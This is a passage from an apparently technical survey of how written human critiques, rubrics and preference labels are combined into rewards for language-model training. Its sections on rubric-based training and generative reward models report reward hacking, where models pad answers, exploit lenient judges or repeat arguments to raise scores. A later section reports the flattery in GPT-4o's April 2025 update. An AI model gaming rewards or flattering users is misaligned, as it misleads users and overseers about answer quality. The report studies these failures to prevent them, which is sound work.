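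The experiment gives no evidence that the matrix can separate subjective items from ambiguous ones, though the matrix may still be right. Two experts read the texts and classified them as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their labels did not explain the agreement or stability of the items. The experts also disagreed a lot with each other, with κ between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task. It is safer to use low stability as a warning and then look for the cause.

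### Is there a preference to record?

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some annotators who answer inconsistently have no preference at all, and that developers should check for a preference before deciding how to combine judgements.

The argument starts from survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people often gave very different answers when asked the same political question again, which suggested that many had no opinion and answered just to be cooperative. Other people form a preference on the spot, based on whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that judgements are probably stable when answers clearly differ in quality. They are mainly concerned about questions of values, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

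The researchers looked for repeated ratings in PRISM and found 44 cases in which a person gave the same answer from the same model scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as having no underlying preference and 14 as preferences formed on the spot.

They also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and removing the less consistent half reportedly changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

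#### How strong is the evidence?

The repeated ratings show convincingly that some scores are unstable, but not why. The researchers decided that a rater had no preference based partly on the content, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. Their finding that every inconsistent rating of a greeting reflected no preference therefore follows largely from how they classified the cases. They also selected only inconsistent ratings, so the 25 cases do not show how common missing preferences are, as they acknowledge.

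The equivalent prompts give better evidence, and they illustrate the difference between random and systematic error. In a pair about finding weaknesses in an app, 22.2% of annotators gave the two prompts ratings more than 30 points apart, but the averages differed by only 1.1 points because the individual differences almost cancelled out. In a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24.2% of ratings were that far apart and the averages differed by 14.9 points, so averaging would not remove the instability. Some annotators may also have seen a real difference between the reactor prompts, since a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

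The claim about consistent annotators is the weakest. In that analysis, "inconsistency" is how much a person's ratings vary across different prompts on the same theme, compared with random sets of prompts. Suppose an annotator gives low harm ratings to two questions about preventing theft and high ratings to two about committing it. The method counts this variation as inconsistency, although the distinction is sensible. An annotator who rates every mention of theft as harmful looks more consistent, which could explain why the consistent half gave higher ratings.

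The 18.6% is also hard to interpret. In the detailed results, 17 verdicts changed when only the consistent half of annotators voted, and 11 changed when only the inconsistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 would be about 11%, and 18.6% appears to combine the two counts. Some verdicts would change with any smaller group of annotators, so the researchers would need to compare these counts with how many verdicts change when a random half votes.

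Their advice to repeat some items is still sound, but the absence of a stable preference may matter less for training than they suggest. When annotators with no opinion pick at random, their errors waste money but mostly average out. Errors from annotators who default to the longer answer don't average out, because they all favor length. Repeating items would reveal the random picking but miss the bias toward length, because annotators with that bias give the same answer every time.

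### Should coders agree at all?

Content analysts consider agreement between coders essential. Hayes and Krippendorff hold that conclusions from coded data can be trusted only after researchers have shown that the data is reliable. In *intercoder agreement with atlas.ti*, Krippendorff adds that coders' qualifications should be common enough that any coder could be replaced.

In *One size fits all?*, the psychologists Braun and Clarke reject this standard for reflexive thematic analysis, in which a researcher develops themes by repeatedly reading and interpreting the material. The researcher uses no codebook and treats their own perspective as a resource rather than a source of bias. Braun and Clarke call demonstrating coding reliability in this kind of work "illogical, incoherent and ultimately meaningless". They recognise that agreement between coders belongs in other forms of thematic analysis,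 where several people apply a fixed codebook and aim for accuracy.

After reading hundreds of critiques, one researcher might connect the remark "A lawyer would catch that, but I wouldn't" with "It sounded right to me" and "I had to look this up", and write about people relying on answers they cannot check. Another might use the same remark in a theme about who summaries are written for. Both readings could be valuable, and a κ of 0 between the two researchers would not show that either was mistaken.

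For training, however, many people or a language model usually have to make the same coding decision on thousands of critiques. If one coder subtracts 2 points for the tenant's remark and another subtracts nothing, the reward depends on who coded it. Codes that determine rewards therefore need to be reproducible, at least on average.

Braun and Clarke's argument is more useful for deciding which codes to have. A team that demands high agreement from the start will tend to keep obvious codes, such as "factual error", and drop ones that need interpretation. The developer could instead let one or two people interpret a sample of the feedback freely, turn their best ideas into written codes, and then test agreement. Braun and Clarke might not accept this as reflexive analysis, because they warn against mixing reflexive analysis with reliability tests without a good justification. But the two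 stages have different purposes, and only the second produces rewards.

### What to report

A single κ cannot show whether codes are good enough for training. A developer should report five things:

1. **Agreement for each code.** The report should include confidence intervals and explain how the coders were trained, so that others can repeat the test.

2. **The direction of errors.** An expert codes a random sample, and the developer counts how often each code was mistaken for each other code. The developer should also compare error rates for long and short answers, and for blunt and indirect critiques. In the example above, this would reveal that coders misread 20% of the preferences for shorter summaries and none of those for longer ones.

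3. **Repeat coding.** Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between and preferably in another session. They estimate that 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. The same method works for coders. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, but this allows only a rough estimate. With 20 repeats, a stability of 75% has a margin of error of about 19 points.

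4. **Annotators' confirmation.** Showing annotators the codes for their critiques is useful, but their approval alone is weak evidence. Wu asked 50 people to choose between two answers and sometimes showed them the rejected one as their choice. They failed to notice in 91% of 200 trials, and many went on to justify a choice they had not made. It would be better to ask the tenant which problem mattered most before showing the codes, and to include a few deliberately wrong codes to see whether annotators reject them.

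5. **The effect on the reward model.** The developer trains one reward model on each coder's version of the same critiques, then compares the models' choices on new pairs of answers. Each version needs several training runs, because some differences arise by chance. An expert should judge the test pairs independently, and they should include close cases and short answers that are better than long ones. If the models often choose different winners, or both prefer a long summary with the wrong notice period, the codes need more work even if κ is above 0.8.

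## Combining codes and people into one number

Even when the coding is reliable, a developer has several codes for each critique and often judgements from several people. Training requires one number per answer, so the developer has to decide how much a factual error counts against praise for clarity, and how much one tenant's opinion counts against another's.

### Adding up the codes

The usual method is a weighted sum:

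r = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … = Σ wⱼcⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the critique received code j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is that code's weight. The lease critique's reward of −2 came from such a sum. Suppose the tenant also critiqued the second summary, calling it stiff and too long but reporting no mistakes.

| Code | First summary | Second summary | Accuracy-first weights | Readability-first weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
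| Praise | 1 | 0 | +1 | +3 |
| Factual error | 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Omission | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Stiff tone | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Too long | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |

With the accuracy-first weights, the second summary wins, scoring −1 to the first summary's −2. With the readability-first weights, the first summary wins, scoring 0 to the second's −2, although the penalties for mistakes haven't changed. The tenant preferred the second summary, so only the accuracy-first weights match the tenant's choice. A developer with many preference labels can use them to fit the weights. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) lists other sources for the weights, such as the designers' own judgement and correlations among the criteria.

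Adding up the codes also lets strengths make up for weaknesses at a fixed rate. If the developer uses the accuracy-first weights and counts every unit of praise, a summary with the wrong notice period that is praised for its clarity, tone and headings scores 3 − 2 = +1, while a correct summary that nobody praises scores 0. Few tenants would prefer the first summary. Its clarity might make the wrong notice period more dangerous, because people are more likely to rely on a summary they find easy to read. A sum can't reflect this, because it subtracts the same amount for an error whatever else the critique contains.

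Equal weights can also give qualities unequal influence on the reward. Some developers have a language model score each quality from 0 to 1 instead of assigning a yes-or-no code. Suppose the model gives 0.9 to summaries that mention the deposit and 0.1 to those that don't, but 0.6 to those with the right notice period and 0.4 to those with the wrong one. With equal weights, the deposit then affects the reward four times as much as the notice period. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* identifies this problem and notes that converting the scores to yes or no, another common choice, produces many ties.

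### Separate rewards for separate errors

One way to keep more detail is to add it up later. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked annotators to mark the faulty stretches in a model's answers to factual questions and to name the type of fault. They then trained three reward models:

- one checks each part of a sentence for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence (weight 0.3);
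- one checks each sentence for false or unverifiable facts (weight 0.5);
- one scores the completeness of the whole answer (weight 0.3).

The first two give +1 or −1, multiplied by the weight, at the end of each stretch of text. With a weight of 0.5, a language model summarizing a lease would lose 0.5 at the end of a sentence with the wrong notice period and gain 0.5 at the end of a correct sentence about the rent. A single number for the whole summary can't show where the mistake is.

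The marking took annotators about six minutes per question, no longer than comparing four answers. The resulting language model made fewer factual errors than one trained on the same annotators' preferences. People also rated its answers better overall than the other model's in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%. With 200 test questions, that is 61 wins to 49, which could easily be chance. Even a draw is notable, though, because the other model had trained on this kind of overall judgement. The preference labels were also harder to learn from. The preference-based reward model picked the better answer 57.2% of the time, while the completeness model was right on 70.9% of its own comparisons.

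When Wu and colleagues raised the weight for relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 and kept the other two fixed, answers became about a third shorter. The share of sentences that their own reward model classified as free of factual errors fell from 86% to 76%. Because the rewards are added together, a false sentence with two relevant parts still scores 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.5 = +0.1.

### Rubrics as rewards

A newer approach replaces the trained reward models with a rubric, a list of written criteria that a language model checks answers against. Developers can derive the criteria from human critiques or have a language model write them. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, usually with a reference answer as a guide. The model labelled each criterion "essential", "important", "optional" or "pitfall", and the researchers gave these labels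 weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A second model, the judge, decided whether an answer met each criterion. The reward was the total weight of the criteria the answer met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | First summary | Second summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the notice period as 60 days | 1.0 (essential) | No | Yes |
| Mentions the deposit | 0.7 (important) | No | Yes |
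| Uses plain language | 0.3 (optional) | Yes | No |
| Does not invent clauses | 0.9 (pitfall) | Yes | Yes |

The first summary scores 1.2/2.9 ≈ 0.41 and the second 2.6/2.9 ≈ 0.90. Unlike the three codebooks compared earlier, this rubric keeps the correct figure of 60 days.

Gunjal and colleagues also showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for one score from 1 to 10, which worked best overall. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The model reached 23.9% when trained on scores from a judge without a rubric, 31.7% when the judge compared answers with a reference answer, and 35.9% when the judge had a rubric. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which probably favours models trained on them. The relative gain over the judge without a rubric was up to 31% on HealthBench, but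 at most 7% on a multiple-choice science test.

In this experiment, having many criteria mattered more than weighting them by importance. Removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

### Higher scores and worse answers

Later studies found that models learn to exploit rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the problem to the judge. When a medical model was trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, three stronger models checked the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met. They unanimously rejected 39% of them early in training and 65% later. A typical mistake was giving full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion. With a better judge, the share rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

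Problems remained even with a better judge. The three stronger models compared answers from before and after training with that judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they could see the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they couldn't. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% checked whether they were true or avoided undesirable content. It is easier to list what a lease summary should mention than to list every error it might contain.

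*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) puts more of the blame on the sum. Its researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics and measured two things. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, written by physicians, about whether the answer gets the main decision right. Training with a sum raised coverage and halved appropriateness. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

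| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, all or nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

In the grouped version, an answer gets credit for a group of criteria only if it meets all of them. A group on moving out might require the right notice period, the right address for the notice and the right form. A summary with the wrong notice period would earn nothing for getting the other two right.

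The experiment is good evidence that summing does harm, because the wording of the criteria stayed the same. But grouping recovered only about a third of the lost appropriateness. The missing criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues describe may account for some of the rest, and the group scores are still added together, so padding an answer still raises its score. Language models did all the scoring. Medicine may also be an extreme case, since one decision often outweighs everything else in an answer. In creative writing, training with a plain sum improved the corresponding score by 16 points.

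### Putting conditions on the sum

Other methods make credit for some criteria depend on others. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) models which criteria depend on others, so instructions for giving notice could lose credit if the notice period is wrong. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) keeps the sum but leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the language model to gain reward by using a fixed template.

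*FACES* (2026), a study of chatbots for emotional support, compared a plain sum with a conditional one. Among the quarter of answers with the highest rewards, 2.4% were critical failures under the plain sum and none were under the conditional one. The benefit was smaller when the researchers compared only answers to the same prompt, as training does. A critical failure still received the highest reward for 11.1% of prompts under the conditional sum, compared with 14.9% under the plain sum.

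Strict conditions can hide differences in quality between answers. If a wrong notice period always means a reward of zero, a summary with that single mistake scores the same as one that also gets the rent wrong and omits the deposit. Training algorithms that compare several answers to a prompt learn nothing when all the answers tie. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that when all the criteria were in one group, this happened in about two thirds of the sets of answers.

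A developer can check a rubric for problems before training. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes calculating how much of the score an answer keeps if it fails one core criterion and meets all the others. In the lease rubric, a summary with the wrong notice period would keep 1.9/2.9 of the score, or 66%.

### Majority votes, averages and pooled labels

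People's judgements need combining as well. Suppose ten tenants compare two accurate summaries, one brief and one detailed, and six prefer the brief one. A majority vote records a win for the brief summary. An average records 0.6. Pooling enters all ten labels as separate training examples. With the Bradley–Terry formula, averaging and pooling have the same effect, because in both cases training minimises

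−0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log(1 − σ(d))

where d is the gap between the two scores. The minimum is at σ(d) = 0.6, which gives d = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. After a majority vote, the 0.6 becomes 1 and the 0.4 becomes 0. No finite gap is then large enough, so training keeps pushing the scores apart until something else stops it. A vote of six to four has become indistinguishable from ten to nothing.

Averaging keeps the 60%, but as noted earlier, a win rate doesn't reveal how strong the preferences behind it are. Three very different groups of tenants could have produced this one:

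| Tenants | Labels for the brief summary | Two tenants disagree | One tenant gives different answers when asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans slightly towards the brief summary | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| 60% firmly want the brief summary and 40% the detailed one | 60% | 48% | 0% |
| 20% firmly want the brief summary and 80% choose at random | 60% | 48% | 40% |

The fitted gap is 0.41 in every row, but the developer should respond differently depending on the row. In the second row, a chatbot should probably ask users which kind of summary they want. In the third, the brief summary suits almost everyone.

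Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no number of anonymous two-way labels can separate such cases. Asking the same people twice shows how much of the disagreement is firm, through the difference between the last two columns (0, 48 and 8 points). A "no preference" option shows how many people don't mind. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on simulated data, and the method assumes people answer afresh the second time, so tenants who remember their first answer would look firmer than they are. Even repeated labels don't fully describe the different types of annotator. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that a full description requires rankings of three or more answers.

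### The election hidden in the reward model

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model trained on pooled labels ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, provided the model can fit the data freely and every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

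Suppose three tenants rank three summaries A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. A would beat either B or C in a two-way vote. But A's Borda count is (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6, and B's is (0.4 + 1.0)/2 = 0.7, so the reward model ranks B first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses this as a known weakness of the rule. The rule also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the two tenants' true ranking were B, A, C, A would win by 0.8 to 0.7, but they could make B win by falsely ranking A last.

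Counting labels doesn't measure how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80% of users gain 1 point each when the chatbot leaves out the grant and 20% lose 10 points each, the average change is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, yet 80% of the labels would favor leaving it out. A low-income student could explain the stakes in one sentence of a critique, but their label would count the same as any other.

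### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues counted a pair of responses as diverging if annotators chose different winners and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

They sorted the causes into ten categories, and a pair could have several.

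| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Task:** the request was open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| **Style:** length | 38% | 44% |
| **Style:** format | 20% | 32% |
| **Style:** aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| **Style:** complexity | 10% | 10% |
| **Refusals:** safety | 16% | 0% |
| **Refusals:** the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| **Refusals:** one answer complied and the other refused | 5% | 4% |
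| **Refusals:** both refused in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| **Errors:** false or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The table supports the earlier point that much of this disagreement reflects taste rather than mistakes, although Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the answers rather than asking the annotators. Errors played a part in up to a quarter of the cases. If tenants disagree about two lease summaries because some didn't notice that one gives the wrong notice period, a developer should correct the labels rather than try to satisfy both groups.

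The reward models tested scored pairs that divided annotators much like pairs with an agreed winner. One model was trained on ratings combined across annotators to predict HelpSteer2's ratings from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when people agreed on a winner and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. When there were strong preferences on both sides, the gap was 1.34, closer to that for an agreed winner than for a tie. A language model trained on such rewards would learn to favor one side's choice nearly as strongly as if everybody agreed. Language models used as judges had the same problem. On MultiPref, one chose a winner for 73.8% of the diverging pairs and 73.1% of the pairs on which people agreed.

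Totals can hide these splits. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), MultiPref's crowdworkers and experts disagreed substantially on individual pairs of responses, yet their majority votes ranked the six chatbots in the same order. With ten chatbots, the same amount of disagreement would change the order 86% of the time. Matching rankings of a few models are therefore weak evidence that it doesn't matter whose judgements a developer uses.

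### Predicting a range of judgements

A reward model can also predict a distribution of scores, usually described by a mean and a variance. A summary that everybody finds acceptable and one that people either love or hate could have the same middling mean, but the second would have a larger variance. Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced this approach for pooled preferences. Zhang and colleagues improved it by training on every annotator's label, including ties and whether each preference was slight or strong.

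On MultiPref, their model predicted individual preferences as well as an ordinary reward model (66.4% against 66.3%). It was better at spotting pairs with strong preferences on both sides, with an AUC of 0.615 compared with 0.458, where random guessing would score 0.5. Despite this improvement, a developer who relied on it would still miss many divisive pairs and flag many that aren't divisive.

Two-way labels alone can't fix the variance, for a reason that is easy to see in the formula:

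P(A preferred to B) = Φ((m_A − m_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²))

Here m and s² are the mean and variance of an answer's score, and Φ converts the result into a probability. Doubling every m and every s leaves the probabilities unchanged. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) resolve this ambiguity by adding a rough grade for each answer (bad, normal or good). Their model, trained on HelpSteer3, scored up to 83.8% on RewardBench, compared with 79.4% for an ordinary reward model and 78.7% for a mean-and-variance model without the grades. On a second test the gain was smaller, from 60.9% to 63.0% at best.

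The grades take extra work to collect, and Fang and colleagues took them from other AI models instead of people. Some of the improvement may therefore come from information about good answers already in those models rather than from a better account of disagreement.

The developer still needs one number for training. Suppose a witty summary has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and a plain one has 3.5 and 0.5. The witty one has the higher mean, but if the developer subtracts one standard deviation from each, the plain one scores higher, by 3 to 2.5. Fang and colleagues got better answers with cautious scores like these, as judged by another reward model. But such scores favour answers that nobody minds over ones that some people love, so the developer is still choosing between the two groups of tenants, only at a later step.

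### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI gave a rare public account of a combined reward that went wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

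A small change in the weights can reverse which answer scores higher in a weighted sum. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main signal and 3 points higher on thumbs ratings. The honest answer gets the higher total as long as the thumbs ratings have less than a third of the main signal's weight. Above that, the flattering answer does, even though the main signal is as good as before.

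Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests measured flattery. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

The episode shows that good scores cannot settle a concern about something they don't measure. A larger trial with the same ratings would only have confirmed that users liked the model. The testers' remarks were worth following up because they came from a different source of information, and averaging them in as a few low marks among thousands of high ones would not have changed the result. OpenAI could have asked the testers for the conversations that bothered them and built a test from those. It has since promised to block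 releases over concerns of this kind even when the scores are good.

This one case cannot show that testers' impressions are generally more reliable than scores. It became known because the testers turned out to be right, and OpenAI did not report how often similar doubts had proved unfounded. The testers also had not identified the problem, because they did not explicitly raise flattery in their hands-on testing. Some were more concerned about tone and style.

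The case also doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI says only that each change may have contributed. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback and adds that a single default personality cannot suit 500 million weekly users. Better weights on the reward signals might have prevented the flattery, but they would not have made one personality suit everyone.

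## Training on the critiques themselves

OpenAI's testers had described their doubts about GPT-4o in words, which can't be entered into a weighted sum of scores. Several research groups have tried to train on written critiques more directly. Some train a reward model by rewarding it for giving the same reasons as people, and others have the language model read the critique itself. Both approaches keep more of the text than an ordinary codebook, but something still has to interpret it.

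### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A generative reward model writes a critique of two answers before it picks the better one. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning and reward it only for picking the same winner as the annotators. Rewarding only the final answer works well in mathematics, because bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer. But a random guess between two answers is right half the time, and a model that guesses correctly earns its reward even if its critique is bad.

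Wang and colleagues at Alibaba measured how often this happens on HelpSteer3. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare generated critiques with the human ones, and treated a critique as flawed if the two had too little in common. Among correct verdicts, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's own critiques were flawed, as were 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those by a small generative reward model with 7 billion parameters. (The two large models date from early 2025, so current ones may do better.)

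In one of their illustrations, a user asks about the causes of the French Revolution. The reward model rates both answers as factually correct and ranks the first higher for its structure. The human critic also prefers the first, but because the second contains historical errors. The reward model ranks the answers correctly here, but a model that overlooks errors will choose badly when the inaccurate answer is better structured.

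"Flawed" here means only that a critique missed the reasons people gave. Annotators notice different things, so some of these critiques may have made valid points that no annotator had written down.

### A bonus for matching human reasons

Wang and colleagues' remedy is the bonus for overlap with human critiques mentioned in the first section. A scoring model, GPT-5-mini, picks out the key arguments in both critiques and counts the matches. An argument matches only if it concerns the same answer and points in the same direction. The overlap is then

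precision = matches/generated arguments

recall = matches/human arguments

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

and the reward is

- −1 if the output has the wrong format;
- 0 if the verdict is wrong;
- 1 if the verdict is right and F1 is at most 0.5;
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and F1 is above 0.5, where λ is a weight between 0 and 1.

The scoring model's instructions amount to a codebook. Under one rule, if the human critique reports a fatal error, such as a critical factual mistake, the scoring model ignores everything else in it. In the lease critique, the wrong notice period probably qualifies, so the missing deposit no longer counts. A generated critique that reports both problems then has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, which earns the bonus. If it also praises the summary's clarity, as the tenant did, and the scoring model treats that as a third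 key argument, F1 falls to exactly 0.5 and the critique loses the bonus.

The researchers' test on 49 hand-marked critiques, described earlier, compared several scoring methods. The table shows how often each agreed with the researchers.

| Scoring model | No human critique to compare with | All arguments, recall | All arguments, F1 | Key arguments, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 94% | 86% | 92% |
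| GPT-5-mini | 49% | 82% | 78% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 76% | 76% | 73% |

Having a human critique for comparison clearly helps, since without one the two cheaper models did no better than guessing. The smaller differences are less certain because each of the 49 critiques changes a score by about two percentage points. The version the researchers adopted scored 86%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 73% to 93%.

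The most accurate method was also easy to exploit. When the researchers rewarded recall, the reward model learned to write many arguments, because extra ones cannot lower recall. Its reward rose while its benchmark results fell. Rewarding F1 discourages this, but after longer training the model began repeating the same argument. The scoring model now gives a zero to any critique that repeats an argument.

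Human critiques covered only 36,255 of the 164,062 pairs in the main training set. For the others, another model estimates the bonus from the prompt, the two answers and the generated critique. It learns from the HelpSteer3 pairs, where the real overlap is known. The researchers keep updating it because it becomes less accurate as the reward model's writing changes. In a smaller trial, giving the bonus only where a human critique existed worked worse than giving no bonus.

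Rewarding the critiques raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on all seven benchmarks, from 61.6% to 63.4% on average. (The paper prints 64.8% for the second figure, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The critiques changed more than the accuracy did. They used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 without the bonus, and relied less on words like "comprehensive" and "clear". The researchers also used each reward model to train a language model. Four other models judged the answers, preferring those from the language model whose reward model was trained with the bonus 52% of the time and the other's 39%.

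### Marking a critique point by point

A single overlap figure does not tell the reward model which reasons it missed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, a paper from October 2026, keep a list of those reasons during training. The method has four steps:

1. A large language model, Qwen3.7-Max, turns each human critique into a short list of points that a good critique of those two answers should make.
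2. A second model, the rubric generator, learns to write such lists from the prompt and the answers alone, so it also works on pairs without a human critique.
3. A third model, the verifier, marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the generated critique.
4. A formula turns the marks into a score.

The earlier work on rubrics as rewards checked answers against a list, whereas this method checks critiques. For the lease, one point on the list might be "The first summary gives 30 days' notice, but the lease says 60." A critique matches this point if it identifies the same error, misses it if it only calls the summary too short, and is incorrect if it calls the notice period right. The verifier's instructions contain definitions, examples and a rule that partial coverage counts as missing, so "The notice period is wrong", without the figures, might earn nothing.

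If m points are matched, u missing and e incorrect, then

precision = m/(m + e)

recall = m/(m + u + e)

score = 2m/(2m + u + 2e)

With m = 3, u = 1 and e = 1, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and the score is 6/9 ≈ 0.67. Adding the missing point would raise the score to 0.80, and correcting the incorrect one would raise it to 0.89. Deleting the incorrect statement would raise it to 0.75, so a critique scores higher if it omits a point than if it gets it wrong. But the formula counts only mistakes about points on the list. If the critique also invented a misspelling of the landlord's name, its score would not change, whereas an additional argument can lower precision in Wang and colleagues' version.

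A correct verdict earns 1 plus half the score, or 1.33 in this example, and a wrong verdict earns 0. If all eight of the model's attempts at a pair pick the wrong winner, every reward is 0 and the model has no difference to learn from. The program then shows the model one of its failed critiques with the marked points, without revealing the right verdict, and lets it try again. If the new verdict is correct, the new attempt replaces the failed one. The reasons derived from human critiques therefore help the model both as text and through the score.

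Li and colleagues used 60,000 pairs. Of these, 12,000 came from HelpSteer3 with human critiques, and 48,000 had only preference labels. They compared several training methods on seven benchmarks:

| Training reward | Qwen3-4B, average accuracy | Gemma3-12B, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Correct verdict | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Correct verdict and Wang and colleagues' bonus | 66.3% | 67.2% |
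| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

EnGRICH scored highest among the trained versions on every benchmark with both models. Wang and colleagues' bonus made almost no difference here, a weaker result than in their own paper, though Li and colleagues used different models and less data.

Removing parts of the method shows where the gain comes from. These are the results for Gemma3-12B:

| Version | Average accuracy | Correct verdicts with flawed critiques |
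|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.3% | 17.1% |
| No second attempt after eight failures | 69.3% | 19.9% |
| No reward for the critique | 68.2% | 25.8% |
| Critique rewards and second attempts only on the 12,000 pairs | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| Rubric generator stops learning after the human critiques | 66.7% | 23.0% |

The results in the last two rows are no better than those from training on verdicts alone. The human critiques improved Gemma's verdicts only when the rubric generator kept adapting to the other 48,000 pairs. On those pairs, the generator was rewarded for writing lists that gave higher scores to critiques with the correct verdict, so the points there depend on preference labels, not on anyone's stated reasons. Qwen3-4B depended less on this adaptation, and both of its versions stayed slightly above verdict-only training.

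Even the full method reproduced few of the annotators' reasons. On pairs where every model in the comparison picked the right winner, the F1 score between EnGRICH's reasons and the annotators' was 18% for Qwen and 19% for Gemma. This test was stricter than the one for flawed critiques because it split each human critique into three to seven separate reasons.

Both methods still convert text into numbers twice. Wang and colleagues reduce a comparison of two critiques to a yes-or-no bonus. Li and colleagues reduce a list of marks to a score, and a score of 0.67 can also mean that a critique matched one point out of two. Then, when the finished reward model is used to train a language model, it judges a tournament between several answers, and each answer's final place becomes its reward. The language model never receives the critiques that the reward model was trained to improve.

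### Praise as an instruction

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, treat a critique as a description of the answer it is about. They give the language model the critique followed by the question, and train it to produce the answer that received that critique. After training, a developer puts praise in front of a new question, and the model writes the kind of answer that would earn that praise.

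By Bayes' rule,

P(answer | question, critique) ∝ P(answer | question) × P(critique | question, answer)

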